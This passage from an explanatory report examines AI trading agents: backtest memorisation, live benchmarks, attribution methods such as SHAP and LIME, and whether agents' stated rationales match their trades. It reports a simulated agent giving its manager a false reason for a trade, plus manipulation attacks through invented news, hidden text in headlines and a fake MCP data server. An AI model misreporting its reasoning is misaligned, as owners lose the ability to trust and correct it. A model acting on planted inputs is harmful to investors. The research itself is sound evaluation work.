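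Two half-years can differ in many ways even if the market rises equally in both, so memory may not explain the whole drop. The paper also describes the returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero", which is stronger than these percentages suggest. But Li and colleagues also tested memory more directly, by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 about 2,000 past market events, such as Nvidia's closing price on March 15, 2022. Average scores ranged from 85 percent on prices to 93 percent on how stocks had reacted to events. In a separate test, the researchers changed the news, prices or financial figures that the agents saw, and the agents kept 69 to 82 percent of their predictions. Some of those predictions may have been right to keep, but an agent that follows the evidence should change more of them.

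*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviews research that found that telling a model to ignore later events does not work. Hiding company names and dates isn't reliable either, because models can infer them from small clues. A better remedy is to train a separate model for each year on text published by then. One such model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models, which suggests that more than half of the apparent skill was real. The size of the problem also depends on the task. One study found only a modest effect when models used news to forecast the next day's returns.

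### Live trading against buy-and-hold

A live test avoids the memory problem because nobody knows the outcome yet. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models on managing simulated portfolios for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. When the models chose among 15 large US stocks and cash, all of them made money, with returns from 1.8 to 6.3 percent. However, the results table omits the return from simply holding the 15 stocks, so a rising market could explain the gains. The formula for the account's value also leaves out trading costs. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, only four of the 21 models made money, and the worst lost 58 percent.

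In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare agents with buy-and-hold. Their benchmark, Agent Market Arena, combined four agent designs with five language models and had each pair trade Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether in August and September 2025. Agents earned more than buy-and-hold in only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset, although the paper's conclusion is that they often beat it. Sixteen of the 23 were on BioMarin, which fell, so an agent could beat buy-and-hold by staying out or betting against the stock. Tesla rose 46.9 percent, and the best agent trading it made 40.8 percent, with smaller swings. One design produced identical returns whichever language model it used, which makes it doubtful that the models were making the decisions. The return formula again includes no costs, which is a common omission. Xia and colleagues found that only 47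 of 80 trading-agent studies reported explicit transaction costs.

A newer test includes fees, though it covers cryptocurrency and not stocks. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 methods on 2025 data. Of the 24 conventional machine-learning methods, 23 made money, while all eight methods based on language models or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) lost money. The researchers then ran 14 of the methods with simulated money on live prices from June to September 2026. This time, six of the eight conventional methods lost money, while all six methods based on language models or reinforcement learning made money. Only three of the 14 beat Bitcoin, which rose 30 percent.

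Four of the strongest methods traded real money for four weeks, during which Bitcoin rose 11.6 percent. The language model Qwen made 3.7 percent, and the three conventional methods lost between 0.3 and 14.7 percent.

All these tests are far too short to prove skill or the lack of it. Newer models have since overtaken those used in the 2025 tests and might trade better, but LiveTradeBench gives little reason to expect this, because a model's general ability had almost no correlation with its return on stocks (0.05). None of these live results shows that an investor who hands their money to an opaque agent will earn more than one who buys and holds the market.

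### The price of a readable model

A model is inherently interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation, so it needs no explanation added after training. A sparse linear model multiplies a few inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. An additive model also adds up the effects of its inputs, but each effect can follow a curve. A rule-based model is a short list of if-then statements.

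An additive model can miss the interaction between momentum and volatility that led the small network to sell the carmaker. The network's score is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only momentum is 1, and 0 when only volatility is 1. An additive model that matches those three scores must give 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when both inputs are 1, as they are for the carmaker. It would therefore buy the stock, while the network scores it at −2 and sells. A written rule could make the same sale, but somebody would first have to discover that the combination matters.

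Such interactions explain much of the networks' advantage in the study by Gu and colleagues. Their additive model allowed curved relationships but no interactions, and its R² of 0.19 percent was barely above the three-input model's 0.16 percent. The random forest and the networks, which can combine inputs freely, scored 0.33 to 0.40 percent. The study didn't test a short list of rules, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a few well-chosen rules would close.

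Esakia and Goltz separated the value of complexity from the value of information by comparing linear and nonlinear models, each with either 6 or 94 inputs. In the usual academic setup, with microcaps and no costs, extra inputs and nonlinearity each added about 1 percentage point a month. Without microcaps and hindsight, nonlinearity added about 0.4 points to the models with 94 inputs, which was only marginally significant, and nothing significant to those with 6. The extra inputs still added about 0.7 points a month after trading costs. So a good part of what people credit to opaque models comes from the data, which a linear model can also use. A linear model with 94 inputs is too long to memorize, but each input's effect on a score is still just its weight times its value.

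The crypto backtest also included a linear model with the same 52 inputs as the conventional models it was compared with. It returned 21 percent in 2025, beating 10 of the other 23 models. The best performer, a neural network, returned 72 percent, so choosing the linear model would have appeared to sacrifice 51 percentage points of return. But that network lost 9 percent in the simulated trading that followed. The researchers did not include the linear model in that stage, so it is unknown whether it would have done better.

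Investors can also use a language model without letting it choose each trade. Li and colleagues built a system in which the model writes trading rules as computer code, and other software tests and improves them. They report a Sharpe ratio 1.4 times that of the best competing agent on data from after the training cutoff. However, the developers tested their own system, and a search through many versions of a strategy can find one that was merely lucky. Still, an investor, or someone they trust, can read the code before it trades, and the rules stay the same until somebody changes them.

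An investor who only buys shares gives up little return by choosing a readable model, according to the best available estimate. When Esakia and Goltz ruled out short selling and included trading costs, a nonlinear model with 94 inputs beat the market by 0.27 percentage points a month. Neither nonlinearity nor the extra inputs produced a significant gain alone. On a $10,000 account, the 0.27-point gain is worth $27 a month, or about $324 a year, before taxes and any fee for the service. A 1 percent annual fee would take $100 of it. An investor who chooses a readable model misses this gain only if their provider's network would have been as good as the one in the study.

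## Explaining a single prediction by its inputs

An investor can still ask why an opaque model sold a particular stock on a particular morning. The usual answer is an attribution, an explanation that divides the model's output among its inputs. For the carmaker, the attribution would be two numbers, one for momentum and one for volatility, that together account for the score of −2.

### Shapley values

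Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined several earlier adaptations into a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which is now the most widely used way to explain a model's predictions. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

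In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and k! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). g(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, which someone has to choose. S ∪ {i} is S with *i* added, so the second bracket is the change in the score when *i* moves from its baseline to its actual value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before *i*.

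Two inputs can be changed in only two orders. With both at their baseline of zero, the small network gives a score of 0. If momentum changes first, it raises the score to 1, and volatility then lowers it by 3. If volatility changes first, the score stays at 0, and momentum then lowers it by 2. Momentum's average effect is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 and volatility's is (−3 + 0) / 2 = −1.5. These add up to the network's final score of −2.

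The comparison can also be with the carmaker's own values on the day the system bought it, when momentum was 1 and volatility was 0. Momentum hasn't changed since then, so it receives 0. Volatility receives −3, the full change in the score from 1 to −2.

| Baseline (*m*, *v*) | Score at baseline | Momentum | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

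Each row correctly explains why the carmaker scores worse than a different baseline. The baseline in the top row is a calm stock with the weakest momentum, and in the middle row it is the carmaker's own score when the system bought it. The bottom row uses an equally volatile stock with the weakest momentum, so it attributes the whole difference to momentum. An investor who has just been notified of the sale probably wants the middle row. An app that shows only one row limits the investor to that comparison, and the investor may not know that others are possible.

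In practice, developers often average over a sample of past cases instead of using a single baseline. If the sample were the four cases in which each input is either 0 or 1, the starting point would be their average score of −0.25, and momentum would receive −0.625 and volatility −1.125. A different sample would give different numbers.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable properties, one of which is that the attributions add up to the model's output. The proof applies only once somebody has decided how to compute g(S). *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several ways that give different answers, so the same prediction can have more than one Shapley explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that data arranged in tables, like most financial data, rarely have a neutral baseline.

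An explanation also depends on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input, and even the sign of an input's effect, can depend on whether the explanation covers a model's probability or its final yes-or-no decision. In the carmaker example, momentum receives a quarter of the attribution for the score. But if we explain the decision instead, counting a purchase as 1, a hold as 0 and a sale as −1, then from the zero baseline momentum receives 0 and volatility −1.

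### Local models and gradients

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behavior near a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of the inputs, runs the complex model on each, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight in the fit. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used standard software at its default settings, with 5,000 altered copies for each explanation.

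Close to the carmaker's values, the small network's score is exactly 3 − 2*m* − 3*v*, so a narrow LIME fit gives slopes of −2 for momentum and −3 for volatility. A fit that weighted the four corner cases equally would give slopes of −0.5 and −1.5, and would predict a score of −1.25 for the carmaker instead of the network's −2. The explanation therefore depends on how wide an area the developer counts as near. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make such a fit reproduce Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP.

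Gradient-based attribution uses the slope of the score with respect to each input, which software can calculate very quickly for a neural network. The carmaker's slopes are again −2 and −3. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes. For a stock with momentum of 0.6 and volatility of 0.3, the slope for volatility is zero, even though raising volatility to 1 would lower the score from 0.6 to −1.2 and turn a purchase into a sale.

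Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging each input's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual values, then multiplying that average by the input's change from the baseline. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the network's alarm is off for the first half and on for the second. Momentum's slope averages (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 and volatility's averages (0 − 3) / 2 = −1.5. Both inputs change by 1, so these averages are also the attributions. They equal the Shapley values here, but the two methods usually differ in larger networks. Integrated gradients also need a baseline, often all zeros. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can be an arbitrary value that makes attributions misleading. For example, a share price of zero is unrealistic for an ordinary stock.

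### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to make a different decision. With momentum at 1, the small network's score is 1 − 3*v*, where *v* is volatility. The system sells when the score is below −0.5 and buys when it is above 0.5. Instead of selling, it would have held if volatility had been between one sixth and 0.5, and bought if volatility had been below one sixth.

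CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) gives the example of a bank that would approve a loan if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio were 4 percent lower. The applicant can lower the ratio by paying off some debt. An investor can't make a carmaker's shares less volatile, but can still see from the thresholds that the system won't buy the shares back until their volatility has fallen a great deal. An investor who wants to own the shares now has to buy them outside the system or change its settings. Knowing that volatility contributed −1.5, or −3, does not help with that decision.

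A counterfactual about the investor's own settings would be even more useful, such as "If the sell line had been at −2.5 instead of −0.5, the system would have kept the shares." The CFA Institute report concludes that retail investors need explanations in clear, simple text that they can act on, and a sentence like this comes closer to that than a chart of attributions does.

Counterfactuals involve choices too. With volatility at 1, the carmaker's score is −2*m*, so the system would also have kept the shares if momentum had been 0.25 or lower. This means the investor would still own the shares if the shares had performed worse, which is true but baffling. A program that looked for the smallest combined change to both inputs would instead report that momentum of about 0.77 and volatility of about 0.65 would have prevented the sale.

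The thresholds also hold only if nothing else changes. By the time volatility has fallen below one sixth, momentum may have slipped to 0.4, and the system would then not buy at all. Retraining can change the thresholds too, so an investor waiting for the system to buy back the carmaker needs to know which version of the model the explanation applies to.

### Correlated inputs and retraining

Many of the inputs to a stock model measure nearly the same thing, such as returns over the past six months and the past twelve. If two inputs always move together, a network can rely on either one or any mix of the two and make the same forecasts. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can then produce models that make similar trades but have different explanations.

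Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no way of ranking inputs can always meet three requirements at once: matching the model it describes, staying the same after retraining, and putting every pair of inputs in order. Of two equally good models, one may rely more on the first of two correlated inputs and the other more on the second. A ranking that matches both models then has to change between them, while a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or declare the two inputs tied.

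They also measured how often this happens by training 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 of the datasets, or 68 percent, at least one pair of correlated inputs changed places in more than a tenth of the models. On a dataset about breast tumors, 87 percent of input pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37 percent for tree-based models. In a simulation of loan applications, 43.2 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants had a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

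Correlation alone does not make explanations unstable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of inputs in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, because the correlated inputs differed clearly in importance. They did not test stock-picking networks, but a network that uses many overlapping measures of past prices probably has correlated inputs of about equal importance, so its explanations are likely to be unstable.

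Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order is unclear. This makes the ranking much more stable, but the average may not describe the model that made a particular sale, which is the model an investor asking about that sale wants to understand. This problem does not arise if the system trades on the average forecast of all the retrained models.

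Correlated inputs also cause trouble within a single model. When software mixes actual values with baseline values, it can create stocks that could hardly exist, such as one with very high volatility over the past month and almost none over the past three weeks. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by inferring the missing inputs from the known ones. But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that these versions split credit between correlated inputs and can give credit to an input that the model never uses. An investor could read that a sale was partly due to trading volume when the network ignores trading volume. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that the choice between these methods has a profound effect when the correlation is strong.

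### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. For image models, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, where 1 would mean that they ranked the parts of an image identically by importance. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less on tables and text than on images.

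*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that such disagreement often isn't a contradiction, because the methods calculate different quantities. For the carmaker, the gradient (−2 and −3) and the Shapley values (−0.5 and −1.5) are both correct. The units can also differ. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the SHAP values are changes in probability while the LIME values are changes per standard deviation of an input, so the researchers compared only ranks and proportions.

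This defense of the mathematics is fair, but it doesn't help an investor who sees two charts with different main reasons and no account of how they differ. It also leaves a provider free to choose whichever method makes its system look most sensible. CFA Institute notes that there is no universal benchmark for the quality of explanations, so a customer can't easily object to the choice.

Explanation methods still make some errors even when the question is clear. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared pairs of similarly accurate models and checked how their predictions responded when an input changed. For both LIME and SHAP, about 14 percent of the applicable comparisons failed the check. The paper concludes that the methods usually identify the most important inputs but sometimes get the direction of their effects wrong.

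### Approximation error

An exact Shapley value requires a score for every group of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, 20 form about a million, and 94 form about 2 × 10²⁸, so software usually scores only a sample of the groups. Lundberg and Lee also offer shortcuts that treat the inputs as independent or the model as linear. Neither assumption suits a neural network that trades on overlapping measures of price.

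Caraker and colleagues measured the sampling error separately from the effect of retraining. They explained one fixed neural network 20 times, each time with a different random background sample of 50 cases. The order of the inputs was unstable for 11 percent of pairs, and this share fell to 4 percent with samples of 200 cases. When they trained a new network each time, the order was unstable for 87 percent of pairs. More computing can therefore reduce sampling error, but it doesn't remove the instability that comes from retraining.

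The choice of cases to explain can also change which inputs rank as most important. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, ranked inputs by importance in 30 random subsamples of 200 cases. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.50 for a neural network for sequences and 0.99 for a tree-based model. The study used different SHAP software for the two models, which may explain part of the gap.

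A provider could at least report the size of the error. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's exact SHAP values and tightens them until they meet. The paper describes this as a first step toward larger problems. For now, an explanation that gives volatility −1.5 and momentum −1.4 may have the order wrong, and an app that shows only "main reason: volatility" leaves out how close the two values are.

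### A test on the Pakistan Stock Exchange

*Enhancing Profitability and Investor Confidence through Interpretable AI Models for Investment Decisions* (Arshad, Latif and colleagues, 2023) applies SHAP to trading recommendations. The researchers calculated five common trading indicators from about 2,400 daily values of Pakistan's KSE-100 share index from 2012 to 2022: moving averages over 55, 100 and 200 days; MACD, which tracks the gap between a faster and a slower moving average; and RSI, which compares recent gains with recent losses. Each indicator produced a buy or sell signal, and a weighted vote turned the five signals into a recommendation between −3 (strong sell) and 3 (strong buy). The researchers tried many combinations of weights from 1 to 5 and kept the most accurate.

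The recommendations were 63.36 percent accurate for the next day and 71.88 percent for the next week. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 53 and 55 percent accurate. SHAP divided each recommendation among the five indicators. In one weekly example, the 100-day average contributed 0.56, the 55-day average 0.18 and RSI 0.16, while the other two indicators had slightly negative values.

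Indicators with larger weights did not always have larger attributions. In the daily version, RSI had the largest weight, 5, but its average effect was 0.22, while the 55-day average had a weight of 2 and an average effect of 0.35. A likely reason is that an indicator has an attribution only when its signal differs from its usual value, so one that rarely changes can have a large weight and a small average effect.

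In a case study starting with 10,000 rupees, the account grew to 11,063 in four months when the system sold each holding after a week, and to 11,165 when it sold after a gain of at least 2 percent. The paper suggests a potential profit of 35 percent a year, about three times the 11.65 percent gain from the second rule. It reports neither trading costs nor the return from holding the index. The published algorithm also chooses the weights that do best on the same fifth of the data it uses to measure accuracy, so the accuracy figures are probably too high.

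The study is weak evidence that SHAP makes a neural network understandable, because the researchers did not use one. They applied SHAP to a vote with five weights, which anyone could have read directly, and to the random forest used for comparison. Shapley values add up to the model's output by design, so their close match to the results of the vote doesn't verify the explanations, although Arshad and colleagues think it does. The researchers didn't report whether the explanations stayed similar after retraining or agreed with those of another method. They didn't show any explanations to investors, so the study can't establish the gain in confidence that its title mentions.

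### A hedging network rewritten as a formula

An explanation can also cover a model's whole strategy instead of a single decision. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, did this for neural networks that hedge options on the S&P 500. The owner of a call option, the right to buy at a fixed price, usually loses money when the index falls. Selling some of the index short offsets the loss, and the standard Black–Scholes formula gives the amount to sell. Zernikov trained networks on real option prices to choose this amount each day and penalized them for daily losses. He then tested them on later data for each year from 2015 to 2023.

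In every year, the networks on average sold less of the index than they would have under Black–Scholes. This makes sense because when the index falls, traders usually expect more volatility, which supports the price of the option, so its owner needs less protection.

Zernikov then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for short formulas, to imitate the networks. The formula for 2016 was

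hedge = Black–Scholes hedge + σ(eˣ − 2.949)

where σ is the volatility implied by option prices, *x* is the forward price of the index divided by the option's fixed price, and the result must lie between 0 and 1. With *x* at 1 and σ at 0.2, the correction is 0.2 × (2.718 − 2.949), or about −0.046. The owner therefore sells about 0.046 fewer units of the index for each option.

The formulas' hedges stayed close to the networks', differing by 0.021 on average. Before trading costs, the formulas did significantly better than Black–Scholes in six of the nine years and the networks in five, by the measure used to train the networks. But in 2022, when the index fell by 19.9 percent and expected volatility did little to support option prices, both did worse than Black–Scholes, and the formula did worse than the network. In 2023, both had more variable results than Black–Scholes.

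A reader can see from a formula this short that the strategy depends on volatility to cushion a fall, and can ask what happens when it doesn't. An attribution for a single day would show that dependence less clearly. However, being able to read the strategy did not make it safer in 2022.

In *X Hedging*, Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026) replaced the hedging network with decision trees, so that a person can trace each comparison leading to a hedge. The trees performed about as well as networks in simulated markets. The researchers relied on earlier research to argue that people will understand the trees, and did not test their own explanations on users.

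### Explaining the forecast but not the market

Explanations can help people judge whether a network has learned something plausible. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026), Shapley values for a network trained on Apple's shares showed that recent buying raised the predicted return and recent gains lowered it. Both patterns make economic sense. By contrast, a developer who found that a network's forecasts depended mainly on a company's ticker symbol would have good reason to distrust them.

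But a plausible pattern can be false. *XALIGN* (2026) notes that agreement between several methods does not prove that the relationship a model has learned is correct or causal. A pattern can also stop working when the market changes. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites research on property funds in which the most important inputs differed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the COVID-19 pandemic.

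All of these methods explain the model's output, whether or not the forecast is accurate. The carmaker's score of −2 forecasts a poor month for the stock. If the stock rises by 8 percent instead, the attributions of −0.5 and −1.5 are still correct, because the calculation does not use the stock's later return. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, even the best network's forecasts accounted for only 0.40 percent of the variation in monthly stock returns, so a perfect explanation of those forecasts would leave the other 99.6 percent unexplained.

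## Checking the reasons a trading agent gives

A language-model agent can explain a trade in its own words, without attributions or formulas. If the agent had sold the 20 carmaker shares, its owner might read, "Sold because the recall will probably hurt sales and the price has become volatile." But the owner can't tell from this sentence alone whether the recall influenced the sale, whether there was a recall, or whether the agent would have sold on a second run.

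### How an agent writes a rationale

A language model writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. It calculates these probabilities from text that includes the owner's instruction, the prices and news the agent has retrieved, the agent's stored notes and everything the model has written so far. This process produces both the trade order and the rationale, and no step in it checks that the rationale describes what led to the order.

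If the agent writes the order first, the rationale cannot have influenced it. The model is continuing a text that already contains a sale, so it is likely to add the kind of reason people usually give for selling. If the rationale comes first, it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the order and can affect it. But influences that the rationale doesn't mention can also affect the order. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites research in which most models preferred technology stocks and large companies. An agent with that tendency might sell shares in a small carmaker, buy shares in a chipmaker and give the carmaker's recall as its reason.

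*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how tendencies from the training data and randomness in word choice can shape both a model's decision and its explanation, so a plausible explanation may leave out what drove the decision. Some developers also train trading models by rewarding profitable trades, which shapes the written reasoning too.

The reasons a trading agent gives can sound plausible. On August 28, 2025, as technology shares rose, GPT-4.1 wrote in LiveTradeBench that its allocation "increases exposure to leading AI and tech growth stocks", and cited strong earnings and favorable analyst opinions. Yu and colleagues used another language model to record what all 21 models mentioned in their rationales. News came up most often, followed by past prices and then current holdings. These counts only measure mentions, and an agent that cites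 news every day might make the same trades without it.

### Reasons that did not drive the trade

To test whether a reason mattered, researchers can change one input and run the agent again. For example, they can remove the recall headline and leave everything else the same.

| Without the headline | Rationale cited the recall | Rationale did not mention the recall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent no longer sells | Faithful | Unfaithful: it left out something that mattered |
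| The agent still sells | Unfaithful: the recall made no difference | Faithful |

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses this test as its working definition of faithfulness. The test can be too strict. If the recall and the volatility would each have led to the sale alone, the agent still sells when the headline is removed, so the rationale fails the test even though the recall was a good enough reason to sell.

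Reading a rationale closely cannot replace this test. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026), which covers models that predict what individual investors will do, has human reviewers judge whether an explanation is specific and plausible. It separately tests whether the prediction depends on the evidence the explanation cites.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) measured the faithfulness of a model's explanations in a related task, sorting suspected cases of money laundering. The researchers removed important evidence and checked whether the model changed its explanation to match. A system that retrieved evidence and then explained itself scored 0.57, and adding a step that tested each explanation against altered cases raised the score to 0.76. The researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that providers could make rationales more faithful by checking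 them before showing them to customers.

The evidence on financial decisions also includes clear failures. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a financial classification study in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match their SHAP values. Some of that mismatch could come from SHAP, since attribution methods also disagree with each other. The survey also cites an experiment in which a simulated trading agent gave its manager a false reason for a trade.

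*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favorable to rationales. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and argues that models' explanations of their own behavior do help. This standard suits an investor, who mostly wants to know whether the agent would sell another carmaker after another recall.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that AI agents' written plans predict their orders. They ran simulated markets with 14 language models, had every agent write down its plans before placing orders in each round, and counted the words about buying and selling in those plans. Agents whose plans leaned toward buying were about 20 percentage points more likely to be net buyers in the next round than agents whose plans leaned neither way.

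These regressions can't establish Ouyang and Sui's conclusion that the reasoning text drives the trades, because a price rise could lead an agent both to write about buying and to buy. A plan can also predict an order correctly without giving the real reason for it. In the same markets, agents were more likely to sell shares that had risen above their purchase price, even after the researchers allowed for the agents' own price forecasts. A rationale that mentioned only the forecast would therefore have been incomplete.

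In some agents, one stage writes an analyst's report and a later stage decides what to trade, and the decision can contradict the report. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 people with nine language-model traders on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia shares. The people's early judgments mostly matched their final actions, but the models' intermediate decisions often differed sharply from their final ones. An app that showed the analyst's report as the explanation could therefore give reasons for an order that the agent did not place.

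### Reasons given one stock at a time

A rationale can describe each stock accurately and still leave out what matters most to the account. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested this with TradeArena, a simulator that stores every decision and the reason for it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made 40 hourly decisions about 51 large US stocks. Separate software reduced any target holding that broke the limits, which included an 8 percent cap on any single stock.

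Alphabet has two main classes of shares, GOOGL and GOOG, whose hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994, where 1 means they move together perfectly. In one hour, GPT-5.5's targets for the two added up to 160 percent of the account, and the software approved 9.5 percent. GPT-5.5 did much the same with Exxon Mobil and Chevron, whose correlation was 0.905. Gemini's targets for the two Alphabet classes added up to 100 percent, and the software approved 5.9 percent. The rationales mostly described each company's momentum and rarely mentioned diversification.

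Simple arithmetic shows what they left out. If two stocks have the same volatility σ and an investor holds equal amounts of each, the volatility of the pair is

σ√((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of zero, the pair is about 29 percent less volatile than either stock alone. With 0.994, it is only 0.15 percent less volatile, so two convincing paragraphs about GOOGL and GOOG justify what is really a single bet.

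The size of the cuts is weaker evidence than the rationales. Targets of 160 percent look more like scores for how attractive each stock was than a plan for a whole account. The cap on single stocks would have forced large cuts even if the stocks had been unrelated. The software cut the targets of a plain buy-and-hold portfolio 2,040 times, compared with 1,200 times for Gemini and 2,924 for GPT-5.5. Still, an owner who read each rationale separately would not notice the concentration.

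Xue also compared rationales with the information the agents had received. Two unnamed models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether. A program checked for claims that the stored data did not support, such as predictions that contradicted the latest price move or references to news that was not in the prompt. With the risk limits on, one model had 18 decisions with high scores for unsupported claims and the other had 3. With the limits off, they had 23 and 10. No human reviewers confirmed these scores, but the check takes few resources, and a provider could run it on every trade.

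### True reasons and false news

A faithful rationale is still misleading if the news behind it is false. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated agent $5,000 to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks for a month at real past prices, without trading costs. The agent made 7.81 percent without news and 11.59 percent with real news. When the researchers fed it news of invented crises and breakthroughs but left the prices unchanged, it made 5.26 percent, about $320 less than with real news.

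The agent in that test chose its own tools and at one point held 77 percent of the account in one stock. Another agent, which followed fixed stages, made 5.83 percent when given false news and never held more than about 19 percent in one stock. One month is too short to measure how much false news usually costs, but the test shows that an agent's design can limit how far it acts on a false story.

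*AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports results from two other experiments. In one, software wrote false financial news and refined it according to how the agent reacted. The agent used 69 percent of these items in its decisions, and 26.7 percent led it to trade differently. In the other, researchers altered headlines on a single day by adding hidden text or replacing letters with lookalikes. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. An owner who checked such a headline on the screen might see nothing wrong.

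False information can also come through an agent's tools. Yan and colleagues replaced the MCP server that supplied prices and social media posts with a fake one. The agent bought during a fake crash, then sold everything the next day during a fake recovery. "Bought after a sharp fall" would have been an honest reason for the purchase. Robinhood's connected agents also use the MCP standard, but the experiment faked the data sources and left the trading connection working normally.

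In a similar test, Xue gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 false reports that their recent trades had repeatedly broken risk limits. All three reduced the amount they planned to invest. GPT-5.5's return fell by 8.5 percentage points and Claude's by 8.9, while Gemini's rose slightly.

In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li and colleagues trace this weakness to a tendency to treat all retrieved sources as equally reliable. Their participants gave more weight to company accounts and market data than to news and public sentiment. They propose having several models gather information separately and keeping what the models agree on. This should remove claims that one model made up, but it won't help much if all the models read the same false headline.

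### Decisions that change on a second run

An agent's reason for selling shares is less convincing if the agent would sometimes have kept them when given the same information. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next piece of text. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) tested a trading model at temperature zero on the researchers' own computers, and identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8 percent of calls, even weeks apart.

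Most investors use a model that runs on a provider's computers, where setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same result each time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) attributes the differences to the way providers batch requests, unannounced model updates and changes in the software that does the arithmetic. A tiny rounding difference can change which piece of text is most probable. Inputs that look identical may also differ. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a date in the hidden instructions can affect a model's results, and that the model's outputs were identical when the researchers kept the date fixed.

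*AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study that reran agents more than 4,700 times on three financial tasks. The most advanced models repeated their decisions 50 to 96 percent of the time. Much smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42 percent accurate, so an agent that always gives the same answer can still be wrong.

Small differences add up over a series of trades. If an agent has a 96 percent chance of repeating each decision, and the chances are independent, it has only a 44 percent chance of repeating all of 20 decisions. At 50 percent, the chance is about one in a million. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which ran several models five times each on the same year of Bitcoin trading, reports that one different action early on can lead to entirely different decisions later. Two customers with the same agent and the same instruction could end up with very different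 accounts.

### Evidence that does not depend on the agent

Instead of trusting an agent's rationale, investors can keep a decision record. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks the evidence in such a record much as an auditor would. The agent's own account of its reasoning and confidence ranks lowest, followed by internal records such as logs of its orders, tool calls and memory. Reruns and stress tests rank higher, and inspection of the model's internal workings ranks higher still. Outside confirmation, such as a broker's or an exchange's records, ranks highest.

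The agent's stated confidence ranks at the bottom as evidence, along with its stated reasons. In one test that the survey cites, every model was overconfident about events after its training. A detailed log also ranks there if the agent can rewrite it, because the log is then just another version of the agent's own account.

The ranking measures how independent the evidence is, but independent evidence may not answer the owner's question. For example, a broker's confirmation is excellent proof that the shares were sold, but it does not show why.

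### A record of the carmaker sale

Here is an invented record of the carmaker sale. It assumes the investor has connected an outside agent to a brokerage account. The last column shows who would probably have each entry, judging by who handles that step. A company listed there may not keep the entry, or may not hand it over.

| Field | Entry | Type of evidence | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|---|
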